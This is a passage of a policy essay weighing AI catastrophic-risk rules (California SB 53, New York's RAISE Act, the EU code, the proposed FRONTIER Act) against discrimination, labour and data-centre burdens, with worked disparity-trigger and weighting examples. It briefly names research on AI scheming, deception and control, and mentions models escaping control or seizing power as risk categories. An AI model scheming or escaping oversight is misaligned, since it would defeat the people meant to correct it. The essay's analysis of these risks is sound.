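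This wording follows a dispute over the March 2025 draft, which put discrimination on a list of optional risks. The digital rights group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act itself names harmful bias as a risk. In a joint letter published by CDT, civil society groups complained that the draft included fundamental rights only for information. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible EU commissioner, argued that once a model qualifies for these rules, there is no need to narrow its risks any further.

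The critics won part of what they wanted, because developers who sign the final code must consider fundamental rights. But the narrowing conditions remain, so a developer can consider discrimination, conclude that it is not systemic and do nothing more about it.

### Company frameworks and two exceptions

The state laws and the EU code leave developers to set many of their own thresholds, which they publish in frontier safety frameworks. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. When a model reaches a threshold for dangerous capability, the company has to add safeguards or stop. Most frameworks have no such threshold for a model that performs much worse for one racial group or puts Black people at a disadvantage in housing or employment.

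Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA, a chip company that also makes AI models, covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

Cohere's wording is broader, because NVIDIA's covers only unlawful discrimination. If a country's courts accept unequal effects that nobody intended, NVIDIA's wording may not cover a model that has them. Still, both companies have shown that a framework can mention discrimination and remain workable.

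### Reasons for a separate category

Some harms cannot be reversed. A city can correct a faulty benefits program after the first hundred errors and repay the claimants, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. A company also can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so the threat of lawsuits is less effective at preventing catastrophes than at preventing smaller harms. These are good reasons to demand precautions in advance, but weaker reasons to ignore scattered harms, which a government can correct only if it notices them. Dutch officials, for example, wrongly accused parents of fraud for six years.

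Rules also focus on catastrophic risk because duties about it are easier to define clearly. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Engineers can test a model against a list of weapons, but a duty to be fair is much vaguer because some measures of fairness conflict.

But the current rules aren't entirely clear either. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have usually been too high, which suggests that outsiders can't easily verify whether a model meets the computing threshold. Legislators can also write clear rules about harm to individuals. In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban applies even if there is only one victim.

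Expertise is scarce as well. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If that unit also had to investigate biased hiring, it would have less time for biological weapons, but the two jobs need different people. Checking whether a filter works in Hausa doesn't require a virologist, for example, so a separately funded team could do that work without taking staff from the safety unit.

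### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act deals with discrimination mainly through its rules for high-risk systems. The rules depend on what a system is used for, so they can cover a small model, and they set no minimum number of victims. They apply to uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A welfare model like Amsterdam's would probably count as high-risk. Companies will have to document such systems, manage their quality and assess whether they meet the law's requirements.

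Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law called the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to prepare for technical standards that are still unfinished.

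The delay doesn't apply to the duties on advanced general-purpose models, so Europe's rules on catastrophic risk are already in force. Its main AI rules protecting job applicants and benefit claimants are still a year away. Neither set does much to protect data workers or people who live near data centres. The "critical infrastructure" category covers AI that helps run a power grid, for example, but not the burden a new data centre puts on the grid.

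### What safety researchers study

Researchers make a similar division between AI safety and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total, and in 2025 they overtook papers on AI ethics.

| Share of papers that | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
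|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use evidence from audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them in passing, and none names Black communities. Some papers found that toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English, but even these described this as an ethics problem.

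Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so most ethics papers were bound to mention such harm. They classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it was mainly about frontier safety. They did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper on stopping a chatbot from helping with a biological weapon could count as mentioning no harm to anyone.

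Silva and Oduro acknowledge part of this problem and offer three measures that they say do not depend on the labels. One of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, does, because the labels decide which papers are in the safety group. The vocabulary measure is better. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. The most convincing evidence is that 55 percent of those 254 papers appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 percent of all the papers.

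The other weaknesses are less serious. The language model read only titles and abstracts, so it missed any discussion of race in the body of a paper. When a second model repeated part of the work, its labels closely matched the first model's on which papers named Black communities (0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but matched much less on whether safety or ethics was a main goal (0.46). One of the researchers reviewed 131 labels on which the models differed and sided with the original model on 73 percent.

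Silva and Oduro also count only 28 safety papers on catastrophic risk, which is probably an undercount. The figure covers scheming and deception, control, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. It leaves out 761 papers on interpretability (how models work inside) and 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), though some of that work is meant to prevent catastrophes. The study also excludes preprints and company reports, where developers often publish their safety tests.

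The growth of safety research doesn't seem to have reduced work on race. The number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.24 to 0.34 percent.

Safety and ethics researchers also mostly write papers separately, according to Silva and Oduro's summary of *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026), which mapped co-authorship. That paper used a broader definition of safety, so the divide does not depend on the narrow one. The map can't show whether the two groups disagree about what matters or simply trained in different departments. Either way, someone who tests frontier models is less likely to have a co-author who would ask about race.

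### Whether other laws cover the rest

Defenders of the catastrophe laws can reply that nobody meant them to cover everything, and that a specialised law need not repeat other laws that deal with discrimination, labour and pollution. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gives this view some support. It reports that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, which makes the RAISE Act unusual.

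This division of labour is sensible, but it protects people only if someone enforces the other laws.

| Burden | Law that should cover it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal effects of software used by US bodies that receive federal money | Civil rights law | Without proof of intent, only the federal government can sue |
| Gas turbines in Southaven | Clean Air Act | The state required no permits for the temporary turbines, and the NAACP's lawsuit continues |
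| Trauma among Kenyan content moderators | Kenyan labour law | No reported compensation more than four years after the first lawsuit |
| Biased welfare or hiring software in the EU | High-risk rules in the AI Act | Most duties start in December 2027 |

The US federal government has pulled back from enforcing these laws. In April 2025 President Trump issued an order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects. Workers and tenants can still bring such cases under employment and housing law. But when an organisation that receives federal money uses the software, only the federal government can sue without proof of intent. The administration has also exempted data centre projects from environmental review and tried to end the Southaven lawsuit.

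The older laws still have some force. A judge refused to dismiss the Southaven case, and another let a man sue over an arrest based on a false face recognition match. People in the EU can also use existing discrimination and privacy law while they wait for the high-risk rules. But some burdens may fall outside these laws. If a chatbot has weaker safeguards in Hausa, for example, nobody has refused anyone a job or a benefit, so it is hard to say who has broken which law.

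The defence is therefore good guidance for drafting laws, but it doesn't accurately describe the protection people have. That doesn't mean the catastrophe laws should provide the missing protection. If a civil rights office has stopped bringing cases, the direct remedy is for it to start again, or for legislators to let the people affected sue.

### How a disparity trigger could work

The EU code still allows a safety framework to include a threshold for unequal harm. Developers must always assess four risks, and they can set their own criteria for others. They must then hold back a model if they judge its risk unacceptable. A developer that treated discrimination as a systemic risk could set a limit on the disparity ratio between groups.

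It would first choose a harm that it can test for before release, such as unsafe answers to medical questions in two languages. It would then estimate the ratio and allow for chance:

Lower bound = (a/n ÷ b/m) × e^(−1.96 × s), where s = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

Here a is the number of unsafe answers in n tests for the group that fares worse, and b is the number in m tests for the comparison group. The true ratio is probably higher than the lower bound.

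Suppose the developer has to act if the lower bound is above 1.25. In 2,000 tests per language, its model gives 120 unsafe answers in Hausa and 60 in English. The ratio is 2 and the lower bound is about 1.48, so the developer has to act. If it ran only 200 tests per language and got 12 and 6 unsafe answers, the ratio would still be 2, but the lower bound would fall to about 0.77 and the developer would not have to act. The framework would need to set a minimum number of tests for each group, or companies could avoid the trigger by testing too little.

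The framework should limit the rate of unsafe answers in every language as well as the ratio. A model that gave unsafe answers 20 percent of the time in both languages would have a perfect ratio of 1, and a developer could improve the ratio by making the English answers worse. The framework could ignore very small gaps, such as 0.02 percent against 0.01 percent.

The response a trigger requires matters as much as its threshold. Stopping a release makes sense when a model could help someone build a weapon, but stopping one over a gap in Hausa could hurt the people the trigger is meant to protect. A company could also comply by dropping Hausa from its list of supported languages. A better rule would make the company publish the gap, fix it by a deadline and keep the model out of clinics in the meantime. Native speakers from outside the company should check the fix.

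Legislators could write rules that cover scattered deaths by adding up harms over time. A law might require a report when the same fault in a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries within 12 months. At a steady rate, the invented case with 600 deaths would pass that mark after about a month. But hospitals would have to record when AI advice played a part, and it would often be hard to tell whether a patient would have died anyway.

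Companies can run tests with written questions without personal data, but to learn who is harmed after release, they may need to know people's ethnicity or other sensitive details, whose use EU privacy law restricts. The Omnibus extended the legal basis for using some of this data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

A trigger in a developer's framework could cover only part of the burden, because developers can measure a model's errors but not all their effects. In the earlier benefits example, software that was equally accurate for all groups burdened one group eight times as heavily as everyone else. Only the agency using the software could have measured that difference, so the agency would need its own trigger.

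## Do rules on catastrophic risk make unequal burdens worse?

A law on catastrophic risk can fail to reduce an unequal burden without making it worse. Suppose a state has ten investigators who handle complaints about biased software, and then passes such a law. The law makes the burden worse if the state moves five of them to frontier models and wrongful rejections rise as a result, but not if all ten carry on as before.

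The laws in California and New York leave many unequal burdens unaddressed. To show that the laws cause harm, a critic has to explain how the rules, or the thinking behind them, lead to a loss that people would otherwise have avoided. Critics have suggested that this could happen through public attention, government institutions, federal law and the race to build the most powerful AI.

### Public attention

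The most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the argument into two steps. Talk of extinction must increase hype and investment, which must then draw effort away from present harms. Either step could fail. For example, ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction.

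Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

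| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the first figure, a small rise in concern, is clearly different from zero. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 points, just missed the usual threshold for significance and did not appear in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

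This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result doesn't show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money.

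Campaigners for rules on advanced AI may even gain by talking about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that concern about AI rises when the harms are close to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. The researchers, who tested messages on 1,063 people, work for advocacy and campaigning organisations. They therefore want an effective message, but this also gives them a reason to find out which messages are effective.

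Experts don't seem fixated on catastrophe either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risk areas that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the top area. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Random choices would have given each area 12.5 percent.

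### Institutions and money

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of an institution narrowing its remit. When the government set it up in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias to the most extreme, The Independent reports. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would deal with those through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

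It is hard to say how much this harmed anyone. Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). If they were right, there was little work on bias to lose. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was still "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. One reason to share his concern is that the institute can test advanced models in ways that few outsiders can, so questions it stops studying may go unanswered. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, further from the department that Kyle said would handle bias.

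The remit may have narrowed for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. Kyle also presented the change as a way to grow the economy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards defence. Besides catastrophes, the new remit covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which harm people one at a time.

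In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute and launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge with up to £400,000, a 250-fold difference. The comparison overstates the imbalance, because Britain's equality and data protection regulators also work on bias. It also doesn't show that the institute took money from anyone, since the £100 million might never have been provided without the fear of extreme risks.

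To show that funding was diverted, researchers would need to track the same funders over time and check whether grants for work on bias or labour fell as grants for work on catastrophe rose. Nobody has published a convincing study of this kind. In academic publishing, Silva and Oduro found that ethics papers held steady at 5 to 7 percent of the total while safety papers multiplied.

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that safety researchers concentrate on misuse and extinction and neglect jobs and inequality. They cite a study in which advertisements for freelance writing and coding work fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT appeared. That drop is a reason to study jobs more, but it is not evidence that safety research took attention or anything else away from workers.

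### Federal bills and state protections

Rules on catastrophic risk can harm people most directly through pre-emption, where a national law overrides state or local law, because this can remove protections people already have.

The main bill before the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. They had earlier circulated a draft to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's office says a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

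The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies. The text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) suggests these results for some invented state rules:

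| Invented state rule | Likely result under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Developers must publish their tests for help with biological weapons | Blocked |
| Landlords may not use tenant-screening software with unequal effects | Allowed |
| State agencies must test welfare software before buying it | Allowed |
| Developers must publish error rates by race | Probably allowed, but open to challenge |
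| Developers must report when a safety filter fails in one language | Unclear |

A rule on error rates has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the ban shouldn't cover it. But the clause that protects state civil rights and consumer laws applies only to those that impose no duties on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A company could argue from this that Congress meant to keep states out of model testing altogether.

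The last rule in the table, on incident reporting, is the most doubtful. The bill lists the "material failure of a safety mitigation" without saying that the failure must threaten a catastrophe, and it defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including a small one. A court might read the provision narrowly, because its heading mentions only frontier AI. If the court didn't, states could not require reports about a filter that fails Hausa speakers, or about one fault that contributes to 50 deaths over a year. Adding "that presents a catastrophic risk" would remove most of the doubt.

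The bill would also limit victims' ability to sue. It would license private organisations to assess the largest developers, then protect those organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue these organisations only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard. They could still sue the developer. In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

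In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting but leave civil rights and child safety laws alone. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

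Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended common federal standards but said the draft bill's wording on state law was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. He also said the draft already preserved state whistleblower laws and the right to sue under state common law. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the team behind the draft had gone beyond its task and that he hadn't read the text (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

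Neither proposal would cancel a tenant's or job applicant's existing civil rights claim, but either could stop states from later extending their frontier laws to cover scattered or unequal harms. The critics quoted in these reports mostly objected that the Anthropic draft was too weak against catastrophe, and the promised revisions address that complaint. Nobody seems to have asked for wording that protects future state rules on unequal harm.

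### The race to build

Some people who fear dangerous AI want careful developers to build it first. Hashim describes Anthropic's version of this argument, in which a leading company gets included in policy discussions in Washington and can argue there for strong rules. Politicians make a similar argument for staying ahead of rival countries. Staying ahead takes computing power, so the argument favours building data centres quickly, which exposes people living nearby to noise and exhaust.

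*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* claims that talk of existential risk in rich countries intensifies investment in AI at the expense of the global South. This is plausible, but companies also invest for profit and governments for military power. Nobody has estimated how much of the investment is due to talk of existential risk alone.

If the safety argument caused even a tenth of the rise in health damage that Han and colleagues project for US data centres between 2023 and 2028, it would add $0.5 billion to $1.4 billion of damage a year by 2028. The tenth is invented, and the true share could be close to zero.

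No frontier AI law requires anyone to build faster. The harm arises when officials use the AI race as a reason to skip ordinary protections, as the Justice Department did when it cited national security to try to end the Southaven lawsuit. A legislator who accepts the case for staying ahead could still require an air permit for every gas turbine.

### What chip controls cost poorer countries

Limits on AI chip exports are partly a safety measure, because they aim to keep dangerous capabilities away from rivals, but they can also affect other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that limited exports to most countries outside a group of 18 close allies, with a standard allowance of about 50,000 advanced chips per country. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips didn't count toward the allowance. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies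 had to comply.

The poorest countries would seldom have reached the 50,000-chip limit. At $30,000 each, that many chips cost $1.5 billion, not including buildings or electricity. The limit mattered more to countries such as India, which have the money and ambition to build large data centres. For a university in a poor country, the more likely problems were delay, paperwork, or a supplier that decided a small sale wasn't worth the trouble. There is little evidence on how often these problems occur.

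Hazra and colleagues write that data centres, cloud services and good training data are concentrated in rich countries, so poorer ones remain consumers of AI instead of producers. That gap would exist without export controls, though controls could make it harder to close. Controls might also slow the Chinese companies that make free models used by people with small budgets. Those people could lose access to useful models, but they could also be exposed to fewer unsafe answers, because the models often have weaker safeguards in African languages.

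### Who suffers most in a catastrophe

Preventing catastrophes can help poor people most. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) used death records from the 1918–20 influenza pandemic to estimate that a similar one in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96 percent of them in the developing world. Since roughly four-fifths of the world's people lived there, the death rate there would have been about five or six times that of richer countries.

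If a pandemic would kill poor people at a higher rate, a rule that makes one less likely prevents more deaths per person among the poor. Suppose a pandemic would kill 6,000 people per million in poor countries and 1,000 per million in rich ones. A rule that cuts its yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would then prevent an expected 12 deaths a year per million people in poor countries and 2 per million in rich ones.

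Attacks on power systems or hospitals could have similar effects. When winter storms cut off electricity in Texas in February 2021, areas with high shares of minority residents were more than four times as likely to suffer a blackout as predominantly white ones, according to satellite images of night-time lights analysed in *Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo and colleagues, 2021). Weather caused those blackouts, and an attacker might choose different targets. But whatever the cause, a family with a generator or a car can cope better than one without. If attackers disable a public hospital's computers, patients who can afford a private hospital can go there instead.

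This is probably the best reply to the claim that rules on catastrophic risk serve only the well-off. But it holds only if the rules work, which is hard to prove when the aim is for nothing to happen. It also applies only to catastrophes that some people survive, because extinction would kill rich and poor alike.

### Rules that could serve both aims

Proposals to slow the development of the most advanced models, often called pacing, could also slow the construction of data centres. How much depends on what companies do with the spare computers. Suppose a company trains a new model every nine months, and a rule adds a three-month wait. It then trains a quarter fewer models a year. If training uses 40 percent of its electricity, its total use falls by 10 percent. But if the company uses the idle chips to answer users' requests instead, its electricity use stays the same and people living nearby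 get no relief. A local moratorium on construction would protect a town near a proposed site with more certainty. Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether pacing proposals could become policy.

Incident reporting is more promising. A reporting office could use the same form, deadline, staff and secure way to receive evidence for a model that escapes control and a model that gives dangerous medical advice in one language. Legislators would only have to widen the list of what developers must report. That makes the pre-emption clause in the FRONTIER Act more important, because it could prevent states from trying a wider list first.

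Whistleblower protection could also cover more people at little cost. California's frontier law gives its main protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor's employee in Nairobi who labels violent text is unlikely to qualify, and may have signed a strict confidentiality agreement. A company could agree not to enforce such agreements against anyone who reports a danger to the public or to fellow workers, and include the same promise in its contracts with outsourcing firms.

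Ordinary consumer law might serve both aims as well. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five leading AI developers in San Francisco (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity as evidence. If they won, people could use a law made for misled customers to challenge a catastrophic risk. The case is new and its legal theory is untested. The nonprofits also seek to stop the most advanced models, so a victory wouldn't help someone misidentified by an old face recognition system.

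### Whether preventing extinction should come first

Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. The case for prioritizing extinction risk rests on expected value, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, a rule that cut that chance by one-thousandth, from 5 percent to 4.995 percent, would save 410,000 lives in expectation.

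Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a central moral priority, also counts people who haven't been born. If another 100 billion people would live later, the same rule saves a further 5 million lives in expectation. Environmental justice campaigners see no reason to count people less because of where they live, and longtermists take the same view of when they live. Future people also cannot vote or attend a hearing, so by the usual test they have very little power.

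The argument is weakest on probability, because the 5 percent is an opinion and nobody can observe whether a rule cut the risk by a thousandth or a billionth. At a billionth, the rule saves an expected 0.41 lives among people now alive. An official can, however, count the parents whom a benefits agency has wrongly accused and repay them. A cautious person might reasonably prefer the smaller benefit that is easier to verify, although that preference would also have ruled out preparing for many past disasters.

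In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) attack the worldview behind the argument. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, Gebru and Torres trace these movements' ideas about intelligence to early twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the movements promise a technological paradise and warn of an apocalypse, and that the warning drives believers to build powerful AI first. Harm to one group never counts as existential when the calculation is about all humanity.

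Silva and Oduro cite an interview in which the physicist Max Tegmark was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't follow that the other issues matter less in the meantime.

Defenders have good replies to parts of the criticism. An idea's origins don't show that it is false, and someone can fear engineered viruses without accepting any of the seven movements. People within the movements also disagree with one another, and some want to stop building advanced AI altogether. Extinction would kill the groups that eugenicists despised along with everyone else. The criticism still holds on procedure, because a small, fairly uniform set of people has had a large say in what counts as a catastrophe, and they may overlook dangers that others would notice.

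Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) questions the division between present harms and existential ones in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The paper distinguishes decisive risks, which are sudden events such as a superintelligent system seizing control, from accumulative risks. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and lost trust, until institutions are so weak that a shock brings them down. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued earlier that the harms of existing AI could magnify other existential risks. On this view, a law against mass surveillance also helps guard against catastrophe.

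This gives the two camps a reason to cooperate, but it protects only some people. Wrongly refusing people flats, for example, is unlikely to contribute to the collapse of a civilisation, however often it happens. If harms counted only when they added up to collapse, officials could go on ignoring the others. The theory also needs evidence of how much each harm weakens institutions, which is at least as hard to estimate as the chance of a sudden disaster.

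In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a simpler solution, which is to define AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. Work on bias and privacy then belongs to the field as fully as work on biological weapons, and people should judge each project on its merits. They care about the label because it affects who gets funding, who reviews whose work, and which experts politicians invite. Under their definition, the British institute could not have said that bias was outside its subject, although ministers could still have told it to focus on something else.

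The definition doesn't rank projects by merit. Someone who believes the expected-value argument can accept the definition and still give priority to preventing extinction. Accepting it would mainly change the discussion, because that person would have to compare the two kinds of harm openly.

### Giving extra weight to the worst-off

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. That comparison depends on whose losses count and by how much, but the requirement is the same whether or not the people who benefit are the people at risk.

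One alternative is to give extra weight to losses among the worst-off. A common justification is that a dollar matters more to a poorer person. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, a dollar lost by someone on $10,000 a year counts three times as much as one lost by someone on $30,000.

This example compares three policies that cost the same, using invented estimates of the losses each would prevent in a year. The estimates for the two catastrophe rules are already weighted by the low probability of the disaster.

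| Policy | Losses prevented, worst-off | Losses prevented, others | Total with equal weights | Total with triple weight on the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better appeals against benefit errors | $48 million | $12 million | 60 | 156 |
| Rule against attacks on banks | $20 million | $80 million | 100 | 140 |
| Rule against engineered pandemics | $50 million | $50 million | 100 | 200 |

If everyone's losses count equally, both catastrophe rules rank above better appeals. Appeals move above the bank rule when losses among the worst-off count more than about 2.4 times as much as other people's, so triple weight is enough. No weight moves appeals above the pandemic rule, because that rule prevents more losses both among the worst-off and among everyone else. Extra weight can change the order only when the policy that prevents fewer losses in total prevents more of them among the worst-off.

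The probability of a disaster can matter more than the weights. If a pandemic were half as likely as the table assumes, the pandemic rule would prevent $25 million of losses in each group. It would then score 50 with equal weights and 100 with triple weight, below appeals in both cases. People who agree completely about justice can therefore rank the policies differently if they disagree about how likely the disaster is.
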